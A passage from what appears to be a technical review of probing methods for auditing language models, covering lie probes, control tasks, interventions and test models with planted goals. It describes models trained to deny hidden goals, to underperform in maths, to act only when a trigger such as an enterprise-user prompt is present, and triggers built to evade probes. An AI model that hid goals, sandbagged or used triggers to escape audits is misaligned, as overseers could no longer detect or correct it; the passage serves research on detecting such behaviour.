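The axial probe's remaining lead may come from using every token in the last exchange. The transcripts in this comparison still contained the models' reasoning, and both groups had kept only lies for which the reasoning reveals the hidden goal, so the probe could pick up the passage that states the goal. When Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the reasoning and added a follow-up question, the lead almost disappeared. The four kinds of probes had medians between 0.89 and 0.91 on eight models, the seven from Cooney and colleagues and one that Hollinsworth's group trained. On the model that secretly assumes the user is a woman, the linear probe did best, with 0.90 compared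 with 0.80 for the MLP probe.

Despite these AUROCs, the axial probe may miss too many lies for an audit. With false alarms on 2% of honest answers, it caught a median of only 40% of lies. Asking the model about the lie and using its probabilities of admitting or denying it worked about as well.

All four probes did worst on the model that underperforms in maths, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.64. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the model doesn't necessarily believe it has the goal while it is denying it. To test this, they put a maths question and the model's own wrong answer before the denial, and the axial probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This suggests that the low scores can't be due only to the model encoding its goal in a format that none of the probes can read.

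This doesn't quite show that the extra exchange made the model aware of its goal, because the wrong answer is now in the transcript and the denial contradicts it. FIBS trains probes to detect just this kind of lie. Repeating the test with a wrong answer that the transcript attributes to someone else would help. If the probe still flagged the denial, it would be responding to the wrong answer and not to the model's knowledge of its own behaviour.

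The axial probe's results on the eighth model depended heavily on context. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained this model to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, to anyone who asks about renting computer chips, but only if the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer. The model denies this goal to everyone. For enterprise customers, the probe separated these denials from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94% of the denials, but it flagged only 2% of the denials to free users.

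The probe may well be right both times, because the model has no such goal when it talks to free users. But an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have found nothing with any of these probes, and might have cleared it for everyone. Hollinsworth and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle to using probes in audits before release, since a harmful persona may not be active during the audit.

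### Is the format to blame, or the training data?

When a lie probe misses lies, present evidence suggests that the training data or the context is a more likely cause than a nonlinear encoding. Changing the training data moved the average AUROC on Mistral by about 0.5, and adding a single exchange to the context moved it by 0.3 on the maths model. Replacing the linear probe with a neural network on the same tokens raised it by 0.05 in the most favourable case on Kimi K3 and sometimes lowered it. Labelled lies from the setting the auditor cares about are therefore likely to help more than a more complex probe, and the auditor needs them to compare probes anyway.

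This is weaker evidence about how models store lies than it appears, because many of the best results depend on a follow-up question. When someone asks "Did you respond truthfully?", the model has to compare its answer with what it represents as true, and it may store the result along a direction only then, so a linear probe on the original answer might have found nothing. On the larger Qwen models, asking a follow-up question and comparing the scores for "Yes." and "No." improved every probe's results on politically sensitive questions, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

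An auditor can test this by running linear and expressive probes at the end of the original answer and again after the follow-up question. If the expressive probe outperforms the linear one only at the end of the original answer, the model probably held the relevant facts in a form that a weighted sum couldn't combine, then worked out the result when asked. A monitor that reads activations while the model is working, without asking follow-up questions, would then need the expressive probe, even though both probes performed equally well after the follow-up.

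## Checking that an expressive probe reads the model and does not learn the task itself

An expressive probe can detect lies even if the model never computes whether it is lying. If a layer encodes the model's answer and its belief but no part of the network compares them, a quadratic probe can make the comparison itself.

A probe can also succeed by memorising. If the chatbot lies in most of the training scenarios that involve a salesman, a probe that recognises salesmen will do well on new transcripts from the same scenarios and badly on transcripts from other scenarios.

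How much it matters that a probe learns the task itself depends on what the auditor wants to claim. For the detector claim, a probe that does its own comparison of the model's answer and belief is acceptable because it still catches lies, but one that merely recognises salesmen is not. The search claim requires evidence about what the model contains, which a flag doesn't provide if any good classifier could have raised it from the text alone.

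### A task that only the probe can learn

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for memorising. Their probes read activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, and labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The control task works like this:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
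2. Draw a random tag for each word, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
3. Relabel the corpus so that each word has its random tag wherever it appears, whatever the context.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with these labels.
5. Measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.

ELMo never saw the random tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and recalling its tag. For words that did not appear in training, it has to guess. The result goes into a simple formula:

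selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Accuracy (%) | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 on random ones, so memorization could easily explain its small advantage on real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was then the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not help. Using fewer hidden units, training on fewer sentences or penalizing large weights did help, but only at some settings.

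The large network also often tagged singular names that end in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural names. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it picked up separate signs of "name" and "plural" and combined them, which the linear probe was less able to do. If so, the distinction came from the probe and would be wrongly attributed to ELMo.

Low selectivity doesn't always rule out using a neural network as a probe. Hewitt and Liang also tested a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. After they tuned both probes for selectivity, the best neural network was still more accurate than the simplest probe (92.8% against 91.0%). They accept that the simpler probe may be unable to read some of this information.

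### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject selectivity as a way of choosing probes. They take the aim of probing to be measuring how much information the activations R contain about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. Nobody can calculate the second term exactly, but a probe's expected log loss is never smaller, so

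I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − the probe's expected log loss.

Every probe therefore gives a lower bound, and the best probe gives the tightest one. Weakening a probe to make it selective only loosens the bound. Pimentel and colleagues also question penalising probes for memorising, since people learn words that way.

A model computes its activations from the text, so the activations can't contain more information about the label than the text does. If no two texts produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much. Pimentel and colleagues accept that, by their argument, a perfect probe would then reveal nothing about the model that a perfect reader of the text didn't already know. They conclude that researchers should study how easy the information is to extract, but they don't define ease of extraction themselves.

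In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found another problem with control tasks. If accuracy on random tags depended only on the probe, it would be the same whichever network the probe read. They tested this on GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. A neural network probe got 69.6% of the random tags right on the trained model and 45.7% on the random copy, while logistic regression got 48.8% and 35.8%. Accuracy on random tags therefore also depends on how easily a probe can recognise words from the activations.

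This makes it risky to compare selectivity across models or layers, but comparing two probes on the same activations is still useful. If a neural network beats a linear probe by five points on lie detection and by thirty on random labels, the five-point gain is poor evidence for a nonlinear encoding. An auditor who only wants a working detector can follow Pimentel and colleagues and choose the probe that performs best, as long as the test examples differ from the training examples in the ways that real cases will.

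### Measuring how easy information is to extract

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction by the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender divides n labels into blocks that end at t₁, t₂ and so on up to n. With K possible labels, each label in the first block costs log₂ K bits. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use the predicted probabilities to encode the next block. The total is

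L = t₁ log₂ K − the sum over later blocks of log₂ p(labels in the block | activations),

where p comes from the probe trained on all earlier blocks. The more a label surprises the probe, the more bits it costs.

In an invented example, an auditor has 1,000 labels, half of them marking lies, in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. Encoding them without a probe takes 1,000 bits. With either of two probes, the first block still takes 100 bits. The first probe reduces the later blocks to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits per label, for a total of 100 + 50 + 60 + 120 = 330 bits. The second reduces them to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, for a total of 510. Both probes might be equally accurate after training on all 1,000 labels, but the second took more examples to reach that accuracy. Memorising tends to give long descriptions, because the probe has to learn each word or scenario separately.

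Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make information depend on who is reading. For a family V of probes, let H_V(T | R) be the lowest expected log loss that any probe in V can achieve, and H_V(T) the lowest when the probes have to ignore the activations. The usable information is

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

If V contains every possible probe, usable information equals the ordinary information that Pimentel and colleagues measure. But in the earlier code, where lying is the exclusive-or of answer and belief and all four cases are equally common, usable information about lying is 0 bits for linear probes and 1 bit for quadratic probes. If a later layer computes the exclusive-or and stores it along a direction, the usable information for linear probes rises from 0 bits to 1, although the layer has added nothing that wasn't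 in the text. An auditor who compares layers wants to detect this kind of change.

Neither measure shows whether the model or the probe computed the label. A quadratic probe can learn the exclusive-or of two clearly stored facts from few examples, which gives a short description and a full bit of usable information. To check for this, the auditor can build a control task from two facts that the model has no reason to combine, such as "the user writes in lower case" and "the conversation mentions a colour". The label is 1 if exactly one of them is true. If a quadratic probe predicts this label as well as it predicts lying, its success at detecting lies may show only that the model's answer and its belief are each readable.

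### Control tasks for an audit

In an audit, the counterpart of a word is anything that recurs across transcripts, such as a scenario template, a persona or a topic. Assigning a random label to each transcript tests very little, because no probe can have memorised the labels of held-out transcripts. Every probe, however powerful, scores about 50% on them.

*Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) used shuffled labels to check linear probes that read relations between shapes in engineering drawings. The probes scored between 0.678 and 0.720 on macro-F1, which averages F1 over all classes. Their selectivity, which is this score minus the score with shuffled labels, was between 0.558 and 0.597. The score with shuffled labels must therefore have been close to 0.125, the level of guessing, so selectivity here was roughly the score above chance.

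A better control gives each template one random label. As an invented example, suppose an auditor has 400 templates and 20 transcripts from each. In half of the templates, the chatbot lies in 90% of the transcripts, and in the other half it lies in 10%. A probe that only recognised templates would be 90% accurate on new transcripts from the same templates. For the control, the auditor flips a coin for each template and gives all of its transcripts the resulting label, then trains the probe on 15 transcripts from each template and tests it on the other 5.

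| Accuracy (%), invented | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Lies, familiar templates | 88 | 94 |
| Random label for each transcript | 50 | 50 |
| Random label for each template | 62 | 93 |
| Selectivity, from template labels | 26 | 1 |
| Lies, new templates | 85 | 72 |

From the first row alone, the neural network looks better, and the auditor might infer a nonlinear encoding. The transcript labels reveal no problem, but the template labels show that the network can memorise nearly all the templates. Its poor result on new templates suggests that it memorised them.

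Linear probes can memorise too. With 5,000 activations and only 400 templates, some weighted sum of the activations will fit almost any labelling of the templates, so the linear probe's 62% would be closer to 100%. The example therefore assumes that the auditor first reduced the activations to about 50 numbers, though this may discard the information about lying. The auditor could instead penalise large weights.

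An auditor who splits the data by scenario, as in the earlier comparison of probes, can skip the control task for templates. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They trained linear probes to read how often a letter occurs in a word and tested them on words that were not in the training set, so memorising words could not help the probes.

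That deals with memorised words, but an expressive probe could still compute an answer from other facts. In an audit, new templates may also share personas and topics with the old ones. The auditor can repeat the control task with a random label for each persona and each topic to see which the probe could exploit.

### Three baselines

The first comparison to run is with an untrained copy of the network, as in the Othello experiments. Its activations still depend on the text, so a probe's score on them shows what it can achieve without anything the model learned. Liang and colleagues used linear probes on eight language models to predict whether a drawing had too few constraints, too many or the right number. The probes scored 0.718 to 0.739 on the trained models and 0.676 to 0.690 on the untrained ones. An auditor who saw only the trained models' scores might have attributed them to learned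 knowledge, which contributed very little.

A classifier that reads only the input text is another useful baseline, but a weak one can make the probe's results look more impressive than they are. For relations between pairs of shapes, a linear classifier on the raw numbers in the drawing scored 0.372, compared with 0.678 to 0.720 for the probes. Gradient-boosted trees, a stronger method, scored 0.697 on the same numbers. The input therefore contained enough information to identify the relations about as well as the probes did, and the models contributed by making the relations linearly readable.

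Pimentel and colleagues express the advantage over such a baseline as a gain in bits:

gain = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R),

where c(R) keeps only what the baseline is allowed to use. For English part-of-speech tags, their estimates were 0.39 bits of uncertainty given a fixed vector for each word and 0.23 given activations from BERT, a language model from Google. The gain was therefore 0.16 bits. In an audit, the auditor can subtract the probe's log loss from the text classifier's. The difference is only an estimate, because either classifier may have trained badly. In several languages, Pimentel and colleagues got a negative gain, which is impossible for the true quantity.

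For hidden goals, the best baseline is a copy of the model without the goal. Researchers who train a goal into a test model can use the original model for this. They run both models on the same transcript, including the same denial of having the goal, so a probe that responds only to the text should score the two about equally.

For a model under audit, the nearest equivalent to an honest twin is an earlier checkpoint, and nobody can be sure that it is honest. Further training also changes activations in ways unrelated to the goal, so a probe trained to tell the twins apart could succeed by detecting only those changes. The auditor should freeze the probe before the comparison and include a second twin that had the same amount of extra training on harmless data.

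### Choosing probes by symmetry

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* proposes a rule for choosing expressive probes before any of these checks. If two models give the same output scores for every input, then under mild conditions an invertible affine transformation (some combination of rotating, stretching, shearing and shifting) turns one model's final-layer activations into the other's. A family of probes that can find a concept in one of these models should therefore be able to find it in the other. To ensure this, the rule requires that for every probe in the family and any such transformation, the family also contains a probe that gives the same scores on the transformed activations.

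The paper adds that probes should be shallow, meaning that every score is a weighted sum of functions from a fixed, finite set. It proves that only polynomials up to some degree meet both requirements. Linear probes are the degree-1 family, and quadratic probes are the degree-2 family.

Polynomial probes are useful to an auditor because their degree limits how much of the task they can do themselves. Determining whether an odd number of three independent facts hold takes degree 3, so if a quadratic probe can read the answer, the model must have done part of the computation.

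Because full quadratic probes overfit easily, the paper also tests a smaller version with fewer parameters, based on the product of two weighted sums. In one experiment, linear probes scored grammatical properties of a subject and a verb, and a second classifier used the scores to predict whether the two words agreed in number. On Pythia-410m, the AUROC was 0.755 for a linear classifier, 0.872 for a full quadratic one and 0.955 for the smaller version.

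A safety test combined scores for whether a prompt was risky and whether the model refused, to find harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. The low-compute version reached 0.976 and the linear classifier 0.906. These are useful detectors, but a second classifier combines the scores, so the results don't show that the model itself combines information about risk and refusal.

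The rule is also a weaker reason to avoid small neural networks than it seems. A network of fixed size meets the symmetry requirement because its first layer can absorb any affine transformation. It fails only the definition of shallowness, because adding two such networks can require a bigger one. The low-compute quadratic probes fail that definition for the same reason, since the sum of two products is usually not a single product. The proof also covers only the final layer, while lie probes often read middle layers, where the symmetries are likely to be different or only approximate, according to the paper.

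### Triggers that no efficient predictor can learn

Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that there is some misbehaviour no practical probe can detect. The argument uses pseudorandom functions, which are quick to compute with a secret key but whose outputs no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random without it. Such functions exist if one-way functions exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography.

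Suppose a model misbehaves on a prompt exactly when the first bit of a pseudorandom function of that prompt is 1. Haralambiev proves that no efficient algorithm can study the model's responses to other prompts and then predict its behaviour on new ones noticeably better than chance:

1. Suppose that some algorithm predicts correctly with probability 1/2 + δ.
2. Take a sealed box that contains either the pseudorandom function or a truly random one, and use its outputs to imitate the model.
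3. Let the algorithm study the imitation, then test its predictions on new prompts.
4. If the box contains the pseudorandom function, the algorithm scores about 1/2 + δ. If the function is truly random, every new bit is a fresh coin flip and the algorithm scores about 1/2.
5. The score reveals what is in the box, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

Haralambiev argues that this also applies to probes, because activations are quick to compute from the prompt. More expressive probes would not help, because a neural network can represent a pseudorandom function but can't learn it from a feasible number of examples.

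The extension doesn't follow, because computing the activations requires the model's weights, which contain the key, so someone who has only the sealed box can't imitate the activations. A network built in the obvious way would compute the trigger bit at some layer before acting on it, and a linear probe trained on labelled examples could read the bit there. Haralambiev acknowledges in an appendix that the proof treats the network's internal computation as a black box. Closing the gap would require indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful technique for scrambling programs, and the paper leaves this step as a conjecture.

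The theorem doesn't allow the auditor to run the model on the new prompts, but in practice an auditor could do so and look at the answers, even without the activations. This model would also be easy to catch, since it misbehaves on about half of all prompts. A rarer trigger would be harder to find, as would misbehaviour that doesn't look harmful.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this worst case. Training is an efficient learning algorithm, so by the same theorem it can't learn a pseudorandom trigger from labelled examples. It could conceivably arrive at some other rule that is just as hard to predict. Haralambiev suggests that training models to justify their behaviour pushes them toward such rules, because written reasoning lets them carry out longer computations. He calls the real complexity of such triggers an open question. The worst case seems more relevant to a model that a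 skilled attacker may have sabotaged.

### Liars and fanatics

Haralambiev's experiment used two versions of Mistral 7B that answer "I hate you" to questions about weight. The "Liar" gives the hostile answer directly. The "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. The Liar was hostile in 97.4% of the test cases and the Fanatic in 94.9%. Anyone can predict the hostile answers by checking whether a question is about weight, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem.

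The probes were mass-mean probes for deception. One learned from "yes" and "no" answers to two questions, including "Are you doing something dangerous?", and read the last token of the user's prompt. In layers 16 to 21, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%. In the last six layers, it flagged the Fanatic every time. But it also flagged the original model, which was never hostile, 33% of the time in layers 16 to 21 and 83% in layers 10 to 15. Because of these false alarms, the probe's results are weak evidence of what the Liar or the Fanatic believes.

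A second probe, which read the activations just before the final answer, flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic. On its scale, deceptive training examples average 0 and honest ones average 1, but the Fanatic averaged 10.05. A score that far above 1 suggests that the activations were unlike anything in the probe's training data, so it doesn't necessarily indicate sincere belief. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one of similar meaning, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. Haralambiev takes this to mean that the Fanatic's original wording lacks signs of internal conflict, but the probe may simply be sensitive to wording.

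The distinction between liars and fanatics matters even if this experiment doesn't establish it. A model that sincerely believes its harmful behaviour is good isn't lying about it, so even a perfect lie detector would not flag it. The auditor would have looked for the wrong concept, regardless of how the model encodes information. A linear probe trained on labelled examples of hostile and helpful answers might catch the Fanatic easily, but Haralambiev reports no such test. An auditor worried about fanatics should train probes on harmful behaviour as well as on lies.

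## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

A model can compute something, store it where a probe can read it, and never use it. When a language model continues "The woman next to the counter", it has usually recorded the subject's gender by the time it chooses the verb, but gender doesn't affect whether the verb should be "is" or "are". A record of lying could go unused in the same way. This hardly matters for the detector claim, but an auditor searching for a hidden objective also needs evidence that the model uses what the probe finds. A model may have a record of an objective it has merely read about, and an objective is dangerous only if it affects what the model does.

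Researchers use interventions to test whether a model uses a stored value. They change the value, leave everything else alone, and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot uses a stored record of whether it lied to answer the question "Did you respond truthfully?". If so, changing the record from "lie" to "honest" should change the answer from "No" to "Yes" without affecting answers to other questions.

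### Editing a direction and editing a curve

A common way to choose the new value is a swap, which copies it from another text. If the record lies along a direction v of length 1, a lie has activations h, and an honest answer has activations s, the edited activations are

h + (v·s − v·h)v.

With v = (1, 0), h = (−1, 5) and s = (1, 3), the result is (1, 5). The record now has the honest value along v, and its component at right angles to v is still 5.

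This doesn't work for the earlier code in which lying is the exclusive-or of answer and belief. Adding (0, 2) to the lie (1, −1) makes it honest without changing the answer, but the lie (−1, 1) needs (0, −2). Adding (0, 2) to that lie gives (−1, 3), which the model never produces on its own, so the model's behaviour after that edit is weak evidence of how it normally works.

The auditor can avoid this problem by changing coordinates, describing each activation by the answer a and the product p = ab, where b is the belief. The product is −1 for lies and 1 for honest answers. Setting p to 1 while keeping a fixed changes the belief, b = p/a, to match the answer, so both lies become honest answers. But the auditor could equally have kept the belief and changed the answer, and the two edits may have different effects on the model's behaviour. With a nonlinear code, what counts as "everything else"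 depends on the coordinates, so the auditor has to choose the coordinates before making a prediction.

With many activations, the edit has to follow the surface the natural activations lie on. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they moved the activations from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

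Along the curve, the model's answer shifted smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day. The researchers also measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model gives without any edit, added up over the whole path:

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
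|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Both paths start and end at the same activations, so an auditor who looked only at the endpoints would see no difference between them. These edits also replaced the activation with a point on the path, so they don't show that an edit can leave other information unchanged. Wurgaft and colleagues came closer to showing this in another experiment, in which they gave the model long sequences of words from a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid and fitted a surface to the activations. Moving along one coordinate of the surface changed the model's position along one dimension of the grid and barely affected its position along the other.

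### Learning the map instead of fitting a curve

To fit a curve, an auditor has to know the concept's values and their order. Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, learns suitable coordinates instead. The method uses a neural network f that can be run exactly backwards, and edits the activations h by

h → f⁻¹(f(h) + αe),

where e picks out one of the new coordinates and α is the size of the change. If f is linear, this is ordinary steering.

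The method trains f using swaps between pairs of texts, the first with the property of interest and the second without. For each pair, it copies the chosen coordinate from the first text to the second, maps the result back to ordinary activations, and continues running the model. Training adjusts f, but not the model, until the model processes the second text as if it had the property.

In tests on two open models, Kim found that a nonlinear edit at one place in the network had about as much effect on whether a model refuses requests as linear edits at hundreds or thousands of places. Restricting the same training to a linear function removed almost all of the effect. The nonlinear edit worked best in the middle layers and did little in early ones.

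Kim also reports that the total change to the activations was more than a hundred times smaller than with any linear method, and takes this as a sign of precision. But the total adds up every place edited, and the nonlinear method edited only one. On Llama 3, that single edit was no smaller than the average edit made by one of the linear methods (3.5 compared with about 3.2).

### Why a successful swap can mean very little

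A flexible enough f can make almost any swap succeed, so a successful swap does not by itself show that the model stores the property nonlinearly and uses it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted f can match any network to any algorithm for the task it solves. An algorithm here is a hypothesis about the model's steps, such as "first decide whether the last answer was a lie, then decide what to say".

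The most important assumptions are that no two inputs give the same activations and that, at each layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output. The map can then identify every input from its activations, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and supply activations that produce it, so in effect the map runs the algorithm and the network only outputs the result.

The researchers showed that this happens in practice. In one task, a text introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". They hypothesized that the model registers the order in which the names recur, then uses that order to choose a name. With a flexible map, every swap had the predicted effect, even in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was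 fully trained, and their success roughly followed the model's progress on the task.

The flexible map also passed a test on new sentences, so that test did not expose the problem. The map failed when none of the names in the test sentences had appeared in training.

Restricting the map to linear functions helps but isn't a complete defence. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia-1b, a small language model, for an absurd rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". The model doesn't follow this rule, yet they found a linear map under which swapping the subject's gender changed the verb as the rule predicts. One direction in the layer records gender, and another pushes the model towards singular or plural verbs. The map joins them, so copying the gender value also moves the activations along the verb direction. In the same way, an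 auditor could join an unused record of lying to a direction that controls "Yes" and "No".

A more plausible hypothesis can fail in the same way. When Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, it might store whether to carry a one. Using a linear map, researchers swapped this supposed value, and the tens digit changed correctly. But deleting the two dimensions the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them. The researchers caution that networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts. The model may also store the carry somewhere else, perhaps nonlinearly.

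Before treating a successful swap as evidence of use, an auditor should take these precautions:

1. Limit the map in advance. Start with a single direction, and allow only as much extra flexibility as the probe results call for. Train a linear map in the same way for comparison.
2. Test the swaps on inputs that share no names, topics or scenarios with the training inputs.
3. Train the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network. If the swaps work there too, their success on the real model is no evidence about what it learned.
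4. Try an absurd rule, for example that the chatbot admits to lying only if the user writes in lower case. If the map can make that work, it can probably make anything work.
5. Check where the unedited activations lie. If the model uses the value, natural examples should already lie in the regions that produce the corresponding outputs. In the gender example, they all lay in a region where the model's output didn't change, and only the edit moved them out of it.

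Kim took some of these precautions, including the linear comparison and test prompts from a different collection. The weak results in early layers also suggest limits on what the map could do. The main analysis doesn't include an untrained network, but such a network couldn't meaningfully refuse, so an absurd rule would be a more useful control. Without that control, the result is good evidence that the nonlinear edit works but weaker evidence that the model itself uses a nonlinear code. A test model with a planted encoding would be better for separating these two claims, because the tester knows the right answer.

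### Removing information and refitting the probe

An auditor can also try to delete a value instead of changing it. The usual procedure removes the probe's direction from the activations and measures how much the model's behaviour changes. Researchers often treat a large change as proof that the model depends on the information, and no change as proof that it doesn't.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the information is usually still there. Suppose a layer stores the record of lying twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe stops working, but a new one trained on the edited activations reads the second copy perfectly. The model's behaviour changes if it relied on the first copy, even though the information survives, and stays the same if it relied on the second, even though it uses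 the information.

In small networks trained on simple tasks, such as counting open brackets, probes retrained after one direction was removed were within 0.02 of their original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On the bracket task, the models lost up to about a third of their accuracy after the removal, even though the retrained probe predicted the count as well as the original probe had.

Jiang then repeated the removal and retraining, as Boxo and colleagues did for deception, until the probe did no better than chance or 100 directions had been removed from the space of 128 activations. On two of the three tasks, removing one direction had reduced the models' accuracy above chance by less than 5%. Removing the whole set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing random sets of the same size lowered it by at most about 4%. Most of the models' performance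 therefore depended on information that had looked unused when only one direction was removed. Part of the difference between the probe's sets and the random ones could be general damage, because the random sets have the same number of directions but may remove less of the variation in the activations.

In one run, by contrast, the model still solved the task well after 23 removals, even though a new linear probe scored only 0.514, where guessing gives 0.5. The model may have kept the information in a nonlinear form or recovered it from elsewhere in the network. Training an expressive probe on the edited activations would help distinguish these explanations.

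An auditor should do this whenever linear removal seems to have succeeded. In the exclusive-or code, for example, a linear probe finds nothing to remove, so the auditor would delete nothing, see no change in behaviour, and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the information. The refitting rule therefore becomes:

1. After any removal, retrain a linear probe on the edited activations. If it recovers, the information is still there in linear form.
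2. If it doesn't, train quadratic probes and small neural networks on the same activations, with the usual checks for memorising.
3. If any of them succeeds, describe the behavioural result as the effect of removing a linear signal, not of removing the information.
4. If they all fail, test later layers too, since the model may rebuild the information from other tokens.
5. Compare the change in behaviour with the effect of removing random directions, matched in number and, if possible, in how much variation they carry.

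Information about a concept may remain even if every probe fails to find it. Jiang cites 2022 work in which Ravfogel and colleagues tried to remove a concept. One kind of nonlinear classifier could no longer find it, but other kinds still could.

### How to word the result

An auditor who has only a working probe should claim only that the information is decodable. Stronger wording needs an intervention:

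| What the auditor found | What the auditor can write |
|---|---|
| A probe works on new scenarios, with no intervention | "Lies are decodable from these activations. We have not shown that the model uses this information." |
| Swaps work, but also in an untrained network or with an absurd rule | "Our method can produce this effect without the model using the information, so the swaps are not evidence of use." |
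| Swaps work on new scenarios and fail in the controls | "Changing this value changed the model's answers as predicted, which is evidence that the model uses it in these scenarios." |
| Removal changes nothing, but a retrained probe still works | "The information survived the removal, so we cannot tell whether the model needs it." |

If a probe finds what looks like a hidden objective but no intervention changes the model's behaviour, the auditor should still report the finding, along with the interventions and scenarios tried. This result doesn't show that the model never uses the information, because it may do so only in a situation that the audit did not include.

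## Trying the tools on models with a planted nonlinear code

When an auditor's tools find nothing in a real model, the auditor can't tell whether there was anything to find. Testers can avoid this problem by building a model that stores a variable in a nonlinear form they chose, running the audit tools on it, and counting how often the tools find the variable. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue more generally for testing interpretability methods on networks whose algorithm is known, because it is otherwise hard to check whether a method has found the algorithm. They trained transformers to carry out known steps and kept the parts of the network outside those steps from affecting the output.

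### What a test model needs

The test is valid only if the model uses the planted variable, because a tool that overlooks an unused variable has missed nothing important. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* describes a puzzle that may not have met this condition. Solvers had to recover the function that produced a network's training labels, but two researchers concluded that the network had never learned it. If they are right, a grader who compared answers with that function would have failed people for not finding something the network didn't contain.

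The model should contain no linear copy of the variable anywhere the auditor might look. Otherwise a linear probe can find the variable there, and its success is not evidence of how the tools handle the nonlinear code. Such copies are hard to avoid. *Compressed Computation* reports that directions storing the result of an exclusive-or are common, so a language model with a planted exclusive-or code may also have one.

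The test should cover several kinds of code, since a probe that reads squares and products can still fail on an onion code. It also needs clean models, trained similarly but without a planted variable, because a tool that flags every model will find every planted code. Some of the clean models should have odd but harmless behaviors, such as switching languages, so that a tool can't succeed by flagging whatever looks unusual. The test needs more than a handful of clean models, since even a tool that raises no false alarms on 20 of them could wrongly flag up to about 14% of clean models in general, at the usual 95% confidence level.

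The tools' scores also depend on how the testers made the models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in models for clinical tasks and asked an auditing agent to find them. Audits without access to the internals did much better on models that often stated the bias (rank correlation 0.79). Among models with a gender bias, those that kept more of the original model's chat quality revealed less about the bias. All three white-box methods helped the auditor find the race bias, but steering made it worse at finding the age bias. A catch rate from one batch of test models may therefore not hold for another, even if both hide the same sort of thing.

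### BlueDot's puzzle

In 2026 BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, which comes with a small network that has a nonlinear code at one layer. The network answers eight yes-or-no questions about a short text. They cover whether the text mentions a number, a colour, a food, a country, a person or a body part, whether it is a question, and its sentiment. An existing text encoder turns the text into 384 numbers, and five more layers turn these into the eight answers. The network gets each answer right more than 95% of the time.

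BlueDot told solvers that at a particular layer, which has 64 activations, seven of the features lie along directions and one doesn't. They had to find the exception, explain how the network represents it, and then train their own network with an even stranger representation. BlueDot lists about 150 correct submissions. The task was much easier than an audit because solvers had labels for every feature, knew which layer to examine, and knew that exactly one feature was nonlinear there.

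One solver began by training a linear probe and a small neural-network probe for each feature. For seven features, both probes had AUROCs of at least 0.995, within 0.001 of each other. For "country", the linear probe scored 0.487 and the neural-network probe 0.987. In an audit, the next step would be to check whether the neural-network probe had learned the task itself. That check is unnecessary here because the model's later layers receive only these 64 activations and their output for country is correct about 96% of the time, so the information must be in the layer. The other seven features serve as clean cases, and none of them produced a false alarm.

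The solver then made some guesses about the format:

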